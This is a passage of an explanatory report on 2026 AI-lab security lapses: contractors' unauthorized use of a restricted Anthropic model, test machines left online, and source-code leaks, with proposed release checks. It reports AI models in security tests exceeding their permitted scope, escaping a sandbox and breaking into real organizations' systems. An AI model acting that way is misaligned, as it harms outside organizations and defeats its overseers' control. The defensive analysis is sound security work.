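Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and were still using it when the story appeared on 21 April. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who had documents. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access.

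One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location using information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

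Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the passage. After a tip from someone outside the company in April, Anthropic found that a few people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, adds that the access ran through the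 vendor environment and not the API that customers use.

This is probably the episode that Bloomberg reported. The month, the kind of vendor and the two weeks all match, and the outside tip could have been Bloomberg's request for comment. The accounts differ on whether one contractor or several took part, but more than one contractor may have belonged to the forum, or Bloomberg's source may have known of only one.

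The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. This is plausible because the key worked for several models, but it isn't clear whether any of the others were unreleased.

### What the contractors did and what let them do it

The contractors and their friends deliberately used a model that Anthropic had kept from them, but the weaknesses they found were accidental. A flaw in a data-collection platform gave them a key they shouldn't have had, and the key worked for models unrelated to their jobs. The key's excessive access resembles the missing authorization check in the fern-3 example.

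Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the breach required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The guess seems the least important of the three, because even a correct one would have returned an error if the key had worked only for the contractors' assigned models.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* called the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. The vendor's share of the responsibility is hard to judge because it isn't clear who maintained the faulty platform. But Anthropic decides what each key can access, so it was presumably responsible for this key's excessive permissions, regardless of where the contractors obtained the key.

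Anthropic acted quickly after receiving the tip, but its own monitoring apparently hadn't found the group in two weeks. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would not normally flag someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. To catch such a user, the company has to compare the people using a model with those whose work requires it.

The claim that the group did nothing harmful comes from Bloomberg's source, who had an obvious reason to describe the use as innocent. If the claim is true, the direct harm was small. But the group had access for about two weeks to a far more dangerous model than o1, which was exposed for about two hours. Someone with worse intentions could have done a lot of harm in that time.

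### Test machines with an open connection

The company Irregular tests AI models for security risks before their release. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find secret information hidden on a simulated network. The developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to see what it can do without them, which is safe only while the simulation is isolated from outside systems.

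Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's instructions told Claude it had no internet access, when the test machines were connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither side had known about the error. Several models then gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the internet access as unintentional and reports a second mistake. Engineers had invented a company name for one scenario, and it matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but the domain was obscure and the check missed it.

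The two companies differ on the extent of the problem. Irregular traced it to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, only one of which used the problematic company name. Irregular may be using "scenario" to mean a set of related tests. Anthropic's account is more detailed and suggests a more general fault, since an open connection affects every scenario run on those machines and changing one company name would fix only one of them.

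Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. This may help explain why the error lasted. A company that runs both sealed and connected tests has to set the connection correctly for each one, and an engineer who notices that a machine is online may assume the client asked for it.

Two other incidents that summer are easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and reached systems at Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access for tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their permitted scope.

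### Which models, and for how long

Anthropic has given the fullest list of models. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the internal research model was not intended for general release. Anthropic later described it as roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which is restricted to invited users. The public gets the same weights with stronger filters as Fable 5. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest was in January.

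| Developer | Models involved | Time of the incidents (2026) | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI | OpenAI models, not named | Reportedly May | 4 August |
| Meta | A Meta model | Reportedly May | By the end of August |
| Anthropic | An early version of Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September |
| Google | Gemini | May | 18 September |

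CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests. This may be a mix-up, because OpenAI (2026) described the Irregular and British incidents in the same post but named GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with the British one.

The known incidents occurred over about six months, from January until the problem was discovered in late July. It isn't clear whether the connection was open for that whole period or only for some tests.

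Incidents were hard to spot because they were rare. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorized access among the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular put the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and said that incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular's logs are also full of attacks by design, so a real attack doesn't stand out. These rates don't measure how common the configuration error was, because a test machine could have been online for thousands of runs in which the model never looked beyond the simulation.

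The affected organizations were no better placed to notice. When Anthropic contacted them, the two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete, as it missed a fourth incident. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked whether the company could affirm that there had been only three. Anthropic said its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

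The second search is much more reassuring than the first, but it could still have missed an incident if the initial scan didn't flag it or Claude misjudged it. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### How the news came out

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. By 24 July, Anthropic had found the first three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the problem with OpenAI's models on 29 July. OpenAI seems to have learned of this problem as a result of its own disclosure of the Hugging Face incident.

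Google took the longest to go public. It detected its incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Irregular said it notified the developers late that month (Eastern Eye, *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*), which may be how Google learned of them. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* noted that Google had until then been one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed such an incident.

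Google had told the three businesses, so the delay mainly affected everyone else. For seven weeks after Anthropic's first announcement, people outside these companies could not tell how many developers the fault had affected. Irregular was in the best position to give the number, but it waited for its customers to comment first "out of respect for their respective processes". The Record pointed out that even then Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents.

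Constantin argues that this timing changed how people understood the events. Four companies losing control of four models sounds like a problem with what the models can do, rather than a problem with managing the supplier of one faulty test environment. She is right about the common cause, but it isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure, then concluded in September that its models had also reasoned badly and taken reckless actions. It still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Google does not regard its own incidents as misalignment.

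### The way in and the way out

In both episodes, staff believed an open boundary was closed, but the two boundaries work differently. Suppose a developer gives an outside company access to a model, fern-3, for testing. The model stays on the developer's servers. The testers receive a key, and a machine in their office carries out the commands the model sends back.

To keep outsiders from using fern-3, the developer has to limit who holds a key, which models each key can open, and how long it works. Even perfect key controls would not stop fern-3 from reaching outsiders through an office machine that is online, so the testers also have to block that machine's connections to everywhere except the developer's servers. Sealing the machine completely would still not stop a contractor with a stolen key from using the model from home.

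The two errors also leave traces in different places: unauthorized use in the developer's records of keys and requests, and an open connection in the network traffic of the test machine, which may belong to another company. The instructions to the model don't help detect an open connection, because they reflect only what their writers believe about the network. In Anthropic's tests, the writers told Claude that it had no internet access, so anyone who checked the setup by reading the instructions would have been falsely reassured.

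No public evidence so far indicates that anyone copied a model's weights in either episode. Anthropic said that nobody took weights through the vendor route in April, and that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company first reported. It said those tests ran on dedicated machines without access to its sensitive internal systems. Irregular reported no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Most of these are the companies' own statements, but they are consistent with how the systems were set up, since the contractors' key gave only query access and a test machine that only carries out a model's commands doesn't hold the weights.

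### Vendors as part of the boundary

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organizations probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen".

Contractors greatly increase the number of people involved, though most of them never have access to a restricted model. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where workers talk to models and rate their answers. The filters meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms during those eleven months, because someone had applied a flag meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught.

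Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet these workers. In the Risk Report, it concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even a moderately capable attacker, who could probably have got hired. Its earlier Risk Report, published in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

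The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had typed in about 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that little harm resulted, although staff would probably have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

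While these gaps were open, Anthropic was running a company-wide security effort. It had begun the effort in early April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its sealed tests had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

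Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reported. Anthropic now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to keeping the machines offline by default, confirming this before every evaluation, and watching each run as it happens. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far. Anthropic is still preparing similar rules for the partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

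## Common causes, differences and preventive checks

Eight cases have enough public detail to compare. The table leaves out Llama 3.1 405B, because someone may have leaked it on purpose, and the gpt-oss repositories, because there is no good evidence that outsiders got more than names and a configuration file.

| Case | Material exposed | Failed control | Duration | Who noticed | Could the developer withdraw access? | Developer's explanation |
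|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Weights of two models | Required safety test did not block the upload | Hours; exact time unknown | Unknown | No | Team missed a test in a process it didn't know |
| o1, November 2024 | Query access | Server accepted accounts it should have refused | About two hours | ChatGPT users | Yes | "Ran into an issue" while preparing limited access |
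| Claude Code, February 2025 | Source code | Check on package contents | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Mythos drafts, March 2026 | Draft announcement and other website files | Login on the content database | Probably 13 days for the announcement; unknown for the rest | Outside researchers | Only from its own server | "Human error in the CMS configuration" |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Check on package contents | Hours; exact time unknown | Outside researcher | No | Human error in packaging; a missed manual step |
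| GPT-5.5 in Codex, April 2026 | Model menu and, apparently, query access | Unknown; perhaps a list of accounts | Unknown; less than a day | Codex users | Yes | None known |
| Mythos Preview through a vendor, April 2026 | Query access | Limits on a contractor's key | About two weeks | Someone outside the company | Yes | Contractors used a flaw to get a key |
| Irregular's security tests, January to July 2026 | Internet access for models that should have had none | Network isolation | Unknown; incidents over about six months | Anthropic, in its own records | Yes | Misunderstanding with Irregular |

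Developers' ability to regain control depended much more on what was exposed than on how quickly they responded. Microsoft deleted the WizardLM-2 weights within hours but still lost control of them, whereas Anthropic could completely cut off the contractors' access to Mythos Preview after they had used it for two weeks.

### What the cases share

Three causes recur: default settings that let outsiders in unless someone changes them, processes in which a single action is enough to publish, and reliance on outsiders not knowing an address or a name. Developers also often failed to find the problem before an outsider did, which prolonged the exposure.

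| Case | Permissive default | One action enough | Relied on an unknown address | Outsider noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| o1 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Mythos drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Mythos Preview through a vendor | Unknown | No | Partly | Yes |
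| Irregular's tests | Unknown | No | No | No |

Only the Mythos drafts fit all four. Default settings clearly contributed to that exposure and the two Claude Code exposures, because Sanity serves published entries to anyone and npm packs nearly everything in a folder. A stricter default at Hugging Face would not have prevented Microsoft's exposure, because its researchers meant to make the files public.

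A single action was enough to cause the exposure in the same three cases and with WizardLM-2. The Mythos Preview exposure required a flawed platform, a key with too many permissions, and contractors willing to use both. In Irregular's tests, the open connection had an effect only when a model searched beyond the simulation, which happened very rarely.

Reliance on a secret address explains only some of the exposures. It certainly mattered for the drafts and probably for o1, and the contractors had to guess where Mythos Preview was. A better-hidden address would not have prevented three others, because anyone could install Claude Code, the WizardLM team announced its upload on X, and Codex displayed the model names in a menu.

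Outsiders noticed five of the eight exposures, but this figure is biased. An employee who finds an open database and quickly closes it has no reason to tell a journalist, so most exposures that companies catch themselves go unrecorded. Still, there are good reasons to expect outsiders to notice sooner. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Codex had 4 million active users, so if a faulty menu reached one in 10,000 of them, 400 people would see it. OpenAI's own staff might see nothing wrong with the same menu, since they are supposed to have access to the internal models.

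### Apple and other software companies

Twice in six months, Apple made much the same mistake as Anthropic. On 3 November 2025 it launched a new web version of its App Store with source maps switched on. Within hours a GitHub user called rxliuli had used a Chrome extension to save the site's entire front-end code (the part that runs in a visitor's browser) and had published it. Mendes (2025), in *Apple accidentally leaks new web App Store front-end source code*, saw no immediate risk to security or privacy, but called switching off the maps a basic step.

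Apple soon disabled the source maps, but the copied code was still on GitHub then, according to PC Gamer's *Apple's new web store looks all spiffy*. By 8 November GitHub had removed it and its forks, more than 8,270 repositories in all if PiunikaWeb (2025) is right. The harm was smaller than in Anthropic's case because front-end code mostly arranges and displays pages, whereas Claude Code's files included permission rules and dozens of unreleased features.

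The second slip revealed that Apple's own teams were using Anthropic's Claude Code, which Apple had not announced. On 30 April 2026 the researcher Aaron Perris found two files named CLAUDE.md in version 5.13 of the Apple Support app. Developers use such files to give Claude Code standing instructions about a project. According to Godard's *Une fuite révèle l’usage intensif de Claude chez Apple* (2026), one file described a support chat that combined an AI system called Juno with human agents, and the other covered a shared library of interface parts. The German article *Update-Versehen bestätigt „Vibe Coding“ in Apples Entwicklungsalltag* reports that Apple took several hours to issue a version without the files.

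Nolan lists older examples. In 2018 the names of coming iPhones appeared in Apple's public sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, hours before the launch. Pre-release images from Epic Games and Nintendo have leaked through servers that hold files for delivery or testing, and Google has left internal documents at public addresses. The AI companies' record therefore looks fairly ordinary for the software industry, but it may still not be good enough, given the sensitive material some of them hold.

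### How often such errors cause breaches

The best-known general figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon distinguishes two kinds of error that matter here:

- A publishing error occurs when someone mistakenly puts private data on a public-facing server.
- A misconfiguration occurs when someone puts a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls.

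The Claude Code source map leak is closest to a publishing error. The exposure of the Mythos drafts could be a publishing error, if staff published an entry too early, or an access error, if they failed to restrict a file.

Verizon counted 1,750 breaches under "miscellaneous errors", a group that includes misconfiguration and publishing errors, but also sending data to the wrong person and losing it. That is 7.7% of all 22,624 breaches, so the 8% in Verizon's chart is probably right, rather than the "nearly 9%" in its text. Misconfiguration was among the three most common errors, and publishing errors, third the year before, were just behind the top three.

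Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts the group's share at 8%, down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition. This doesn't show that people have become more careful, because attacks may have grown faster. The full report says errors caused breaches slightly more often than a year earlier, which can only refer to the number of breaches, since the share fell.

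These figures are a poor guide to how often AI companies expose models or code. Verizon counts a breach only after confirmed disclosure to an unauthorized party, so an open database that nobody read doesn't qualify. Of the 1,757 error incidents it collected, all but seven were confirmed breaches, which suggests its contributors rarely hear about the harmless ones. Of the error breaches, 98% involved personal data, which a leaked source map would not normally contain.

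Verizon found that misconfigurations are most often discovered by security researchers, which matches a pattern in these cases. It admits that nobody knows how many less scrupulous visitors copied the same data first.

### The missed step and the missing barrier

Verizon defines an error as "anything done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently". This describes a person's action, as did Anthropic's explanation when it blamed human error for the Mythos drafts and, five days later, for the Claude Code exposure. That explanation is true in both cases and useful for ruling out an attack, but it would apply equally to WizardLM-2 and doesn't identify what to repair.

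After the second Claude Code exposure, Boris Cherny said the team had missed a manual step but did not say which. If the step was deleting the source map before each release, the human error was forgetting to do it. The publishing command then included the map in the package and made it public. No program compared the package with what Anthropic meant to release, a check that could have stopped the exposure.

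The difference matters when deciding what to do next. In the earlier example, a team that releases daily gets a step wrong about every 16 months. Training that halves the rate of forgetting would stretch this to two years and nine months. An automatic check that catches 49 out of 50 forgotten maps would stretch it to 68 years, even if the engineers forgot just as often. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the check and the people fail independently, though a team in a hurry might skip both the step and the check. Even so, adding a barrier is usually much easier than making people stop forgetting things.

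### Checks on a package

The simplest barrier against another Claude Code exposure is an explicit list of the files that may go into the package. The alternative, a list of files to leave out, can fail in a surprising way under the rules in npm's *Developers*, the registry's guide for people who publish packages. Suppose a project has no .npmignore file, and its .gitignore file, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out, contains this:

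```
*.map
passwords.txt
```

npm uses .gitignore when there is no .npmignore, so both kinds of file stay out of the package. A year later someone creates an .npmignore with one line, "tests/", to make the download smaller. npm now follows the new file instead of the old one, and the next release contains the source map and the passwords. The developer only wanted to remove something.

A list of permitted files keeps unlisted files from being published by accident. In an example from npm's *Publishing what you mean to publish*, the list names only index.js, so npm packs only that file, the readme and package.json, regardless of what else is in the folder. A list naming only the compressed program would have kept the separate source map out of Claude Code's package. It would not exclude a map written inside the program file, which many bundlers can do. A developer who adds a necessary file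 and forgets to list it will ship a broken program, but npm advises installing the package locally before publishing, which should reveal the problem. A broken release is also much less harmful than a leak, because the next version can fix it.

An automatic scan looks at the finished package, after every other tool has done its work:

```
build the package, but do not publish it
if any file name ends in .map: stop
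if any file contains "sourcesContent": stop
if the package is much larger than the last one: stop
publish exactly this package
```

The second test would catch a source map hidden inside the program, and the third would probably have caught any unexpected 60-megabyte addition. Writing the scan takes an afternoon, and running it adds seconds to each release. However, it finds only what its author thought to look for. Scanning every app for source maps after November 2025 would not have stopped Apple from shipping two small CLAUDE.md files the following April. A list of permitted files would have kept them out.

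A scan also checks only the contents of the package. Dunya News' *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in 'error'* also gives a doubtful version of events, in which the Claude Code map only pointed to an archive that Anthropic owned. If that version is correct, a scan would have kept the pointer from being published but left the archive open.

npm has since added a pause before publication. In staged publishing, generally available since 22 May 2026, the finished package waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains. An automated release system can put a package in the queue without two-factor authentication, according to InfoQ (2026), so companies don't have to give up automation to use it.

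Staged publishing requires more than one action to release a package, but it mainly protects against a thief who has stolen a publishing token. A tired maintainer can approve a package without opening it, and if the same engineer stages and approves it, the second review may be no better than the first. Approval works best after a scan, when the maintainer can read a short list of what changed. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, staging a package for the first time creates a public placeholder, so outsiders can see the new package's name before anyone approves its contents, which is a small risk for secretive companies.

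### Checks on models and servers

When a company exposes a model through its own servers, there is no package to scan. The equivalent of the permitted-file list is an authorization check, which the fern-3 server lacked. Each new model would start with an empty list of permitted accounts, so even the company's own staff would get an error until someone added them.

Refusing access to anyone not on an approved list would have stopped the o1 exposure if OpenAI's server had no check on individual accounts. It would have limited the Mythos Preview contractors to the models they were working on and, applied to the content database, kept the drafts private. But it doesn't prevent exposure when the list itself is wrong, which is the most likely explanation for the Codex menu and a possible one for o1. It can also lock out legitimate users. Somebody will forget to add a paying customer, probably on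 launch day, and the pressure to fix that quickly can lead developers to give everyone access.

The same principle applies to traffic going the other way. If Irregular's test machines had refused all outside connections until an engineer opened one for a particular test, a misunderstanding between two companies would have caused only a failed test.

A release gate of the kind already described, which blocks any model without a safety approval for those exact files, would have stopped the WizardLM-2 upload, provided that the team couldn't publish by another route. The reviewers' software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any byte of the model changes, and the reviewers sign it. The release system then recomputes the fingerprint and blocks publication unless it matches a signed approval. If the gate also covered opening a model to outsiders, it might have prevented the exposure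 of o1, which was still in safety testing. It probably wouldn't have prevented the exposure of GPT-5.5, since the approval may well have existed the day before launch. The gate wouldn't apply to drafts or source code.

The release gate probably takes the most work of these checks. Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases in a year, or about ten every working day, so reviewers could become a bottleneck or start approving releases without reading the paperwork. Exact matching is also stricter than current practice. A strict gate would have blocked the final o1, which OpenAI had improved slightly after the main tests, until someone either repeated the tests or signed a statement that the changes didn't matter. Signing a statement is reasonable, but doing so often would make the gate much less effective.

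Finally, a company can test its systems from outside its own network. Site-reliability engineers, who keep online services running, already send outside test requests to check that a service works. To find exposures, they would set the alarm to sound when a request succeeds instead of when it fails. A computer with no login could request unpublished entries from the content database every few minutes. Another could use an ordinary customer account to request each unreleased model by name, and a third could download every new package and scan it again. For errors like these, Verizon recommends automated scans of internet-facing systems, along with access lists and standard secure configurations.

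Such monitoring would have helped most with the Mythos drafts, cutting their exposure from perhaps 13 days to minutes. It would have shortened the o1 exposure somewhat and might have caught the Claude Code map before anyone announced it. It could also have detected WizardLM-2 within minutes, but copies downloaded before then could not have been recalled. It would have missed the contractors, because their key was valid and a probe from an ordinary account would have been correctly denied access.

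The probes take few resources to run, but the computer that runs them needs a list of everything the company wants to hide, and that list must be protected too. Someone also has to act on the alarms. The outside suppliers whose cloud accounts Verizon examined took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and permission errors.

### Does a faster release pace raise the risk?

Goldman counted six weeks between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though the gap was closer to seven. The Codex menu reportedly appeared the day before GPT-5.5's release. This one case can't show whether the pace of releases contributed to the exposure. Testing that would require counting all releases, with or without exposures, at several companies over several years to see whether exposures per release rose as the gaps shortened. No such count seems to be public.

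The cases differ in whether haste seems to have played a part. Anthropic's Paul Smith blamed a very fast release cycle for the Claude Code exposure. The WizardLM team, by contrast, hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the process had changed. The Mythos announcement had been in the database for 13 days, which doesn't suggest a rush, and Apple's web App Store was a big redesign of a kind companies rarely do.

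Launching models more often could cause more exposures even if no one is careless. Goldman reports that the Bank of New York had been testing GPT-5.5 for weeks before its launch, so at least one outside customer already had access while OpenAI had to keep everyone else out. If each model spends three weeks in this kind of testing, a company that launches one every 26 weeks has to keep its list of permitted users correct for about 12% of the year. A company that launches one every seven weeks has to do so for about 43% of the year, which gives a mistake in the list much more time to cause an exposure.

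A team that releases every day has the most to gain from automatic checks and soon notices when one stops working. Manual steps scale badly because each release needs the same attention as the last. A team that publishes twice a year can more easily convince itself that a written checklist is enough, but it may have lost track of the checklist by the next release.

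## What release errors show about the protection of internal models

Two days after the Claude Code exposure, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Dario Amodei about possible risks to national security, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). "Claude is a critical part of our national security operations," he wrote, warning that the country would lose its advantage if someone replicated it. The exposed code contained the harness and not the model, so nobody could replicate Claude from it. The exposure supports his worry only if a company that loses control of its source code is also more likely to lose control of its models.

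The inference is that errors in a company's public products are evidence that it protects its internal models poorly. Even if this is correct, the evidence may be weak and justify only a small change of opinion. Poor protection could also mean letting a thief copy the weights, publishing them by accident, or giving query access to the wrong people, and a company could be good at preventing theft but careless about who can send prompts.

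### Reasons to take the errors as a warning

Roy Paz criticized the Claude Code release, telling Nolan that Anthropic lacked the multiple checks normal at a large company. If one mistake could publish the code of a leading product, outsiders can reasonably ask what else at the company depends on one person doing a step correctly.

The people who build products and those who protect models also work for the same managers, under the same deadlines, and sometimes swap jobs. For its security effort in 2026, Anthropic reassigned both product engineers and researchers who had been training models. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, an online forum discussion, one participant counted three leaks in a short time, including an internal memo, and concluded that "something does seem to be wrong". The participant suggested that staff might be under too much strain or that an enemy might be responsible.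 There is no evidence that an enemy was involved, but strain could easily affect several teams at once.

Anthropic's account of its training systems is better evidence than any of this. Developers train models partly on practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, that reward the model for success. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. It discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and found other faults caused by "messy code accumulating over time". In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for various problems.

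None of those mistakes gave an outsider access to a model, but they happened deep inside the company and had much the same causes as the public errors: fast work, settings that nobody had checked, and people who couldn't keep up. Anthropic later found misconfigurations in its internal test environments, some of which its models had used, though it said that no system outside those environments was compromised as a result. These cases suggest that carelessness with settings extends beyond the website and the npm package.

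Exposed documents could also directly help someone steal a model's weights. Anthropic redacts its published security plans partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but it gives every full-time employee the unredacted version. If someone stored that version in a database as open as the one that held the Mythos drafts, a website error could expose how the weights are protected. Paz had a similar worry about the Claude Code files.

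A small group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor, which shows that a determined outsider could have used the model. David Lindner of Contrast Security inferred from this, in an interview with Fortune, that China must already have it, but the group's success doesn't show that any state used the model. A state using the same route could have sent prompts but not copied the weights.

### Reasons to doubt the connection

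The person who started the forum discussion thought the Claude Code exposure was embarrassing but not dangerous, because the weights are the dangerous part of Claude and they hadn't leaked. This is a sound point about the harm the exposure did, but the exposure could still suggest that the weights are poorly protected, unless they sit behind different controls run by different people.

Anthropic said the Mythos drafts had no connection to its core infrastructure, and that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the three incidents of models reaching real systems that it reported in July. The contractor episode offers some evidence that such failures can stay separate from core security, because the failure in the limits on query access didn't spread to the weights or, as The Next Web reported, to the company's core networks. That evidence is limited because the contractors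 may not have tried to take the weights.

A careful company might also decide to guard its harness code less closely. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its coding agent, the same kind of material that Anthropic released by accident. Claude Code earns at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, so it is hard to believe the forum participant who called it "mostly a play thing" that Anthropic ignores. But a company can value a product highly and still assign its best security staff elsewhere.

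Outsiders also see only some of the errors. Anyone can download and search an npm package minutes after its release, but nobody outside the company can inspect a training cluster. Most known errors would therefore come from public products even if internal systems had just as many. This is a reason not to treat the known errors as a fair sample, but it offers little reassurance about internal systems.

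None of the eight cases compared earlier involved a developer accidentally publishing the weights of a model it meant to keep private. This is fairly good evidence that such accidents are rare, since people would probably have copied and discussed the weights, as they did with WizardLM-2. It is much weaker evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a competent thief would not reveal the theft.

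### How far one error should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the disagreement clearer. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI companies, 30 protect their weights poorly and 70 protect them well. An outsider who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that its weight security is poor at 30%. The outsider then hears that the company has accidentally published some source code.

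How much this should change the estimate depends on how common such errors are in each group. All the numbers here are invented:

| Poorly protected companies with an error | Well-protected companies with an error | How much likelier an error is under poor security | Revised chance of poor weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 14 of 70 | Equally likely | 6 out of 20, or 30% |
| 12 of 30 | 14 of 70 | Twice as likely | 12 out of 26, or 46% |
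| 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | Five times as likely | 15 out of 22, or 68% |

In the second row, 40% of the poorly protected companies have an error, compared with 20% of the others. In total, 26 companies have an error, and 12 of them, or 46%, have poor weight security. A quicker way to get the same answer is to write the starting estimate as odds of 3 to 7 and multiply by the ratio of the two error rates, which is 2. This gives odds of 6 to 7, or 46%.

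Two people who agree on every fact about Claude Code can therefore reach very different conclusions about weight security because they choose different ratios. Someone who believes that one culture governs the whole company will choose a high ratio, while someone who believes that separate teams guard the weights will choose a ratio near one and barely change their mind. Nobody appears to have measured the ratio. To measure it, a researcher would need independent assessments of weight security at many companies and a count of each company's public errors.

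A clean record is weak evidence of good weight security. In the second row, 18 of the poorly protected companies and 56 of the well-protected ones have no error. A company without an error would therefore still have a 24% chance of poor weight security, only slightly below the 30% estimated before considering its record.

Comparing companies by their accidental exposures can mislead when some release more often than others. Suppose every release at every company carries a 1 in 500 chance of an accidental exposure. A company that makes ten releases a year then has a 2% chance of at least one exposure, and a company that makes 250 has a 39% chance, about twenty times as high. If release frequency is unrelated to how securely a company stores its weights, this difference is not evidence that the second company stores them less securely.

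If two errors are independent and each is twice as likely under poor security, together they raise the odds of poor security from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%. But the Mythos drafts and the Claude Code map appeared within a week of each other, and if the same busy month caused both, the second error adds little evidence. The two Claude Code exposures, thirteen months apart, are more troubling as a pair, because many well-run companies will publish a source map once, but fewer will do it again after cleaning up the first one.

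A longer list of disclosed errors could even be a sign of better security, if well-run companies look harder for their errors and disclose more of them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long list of its own failures in its Risk Report, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the result "a moderately positive update overall". He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. He acknowledged that his view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst.

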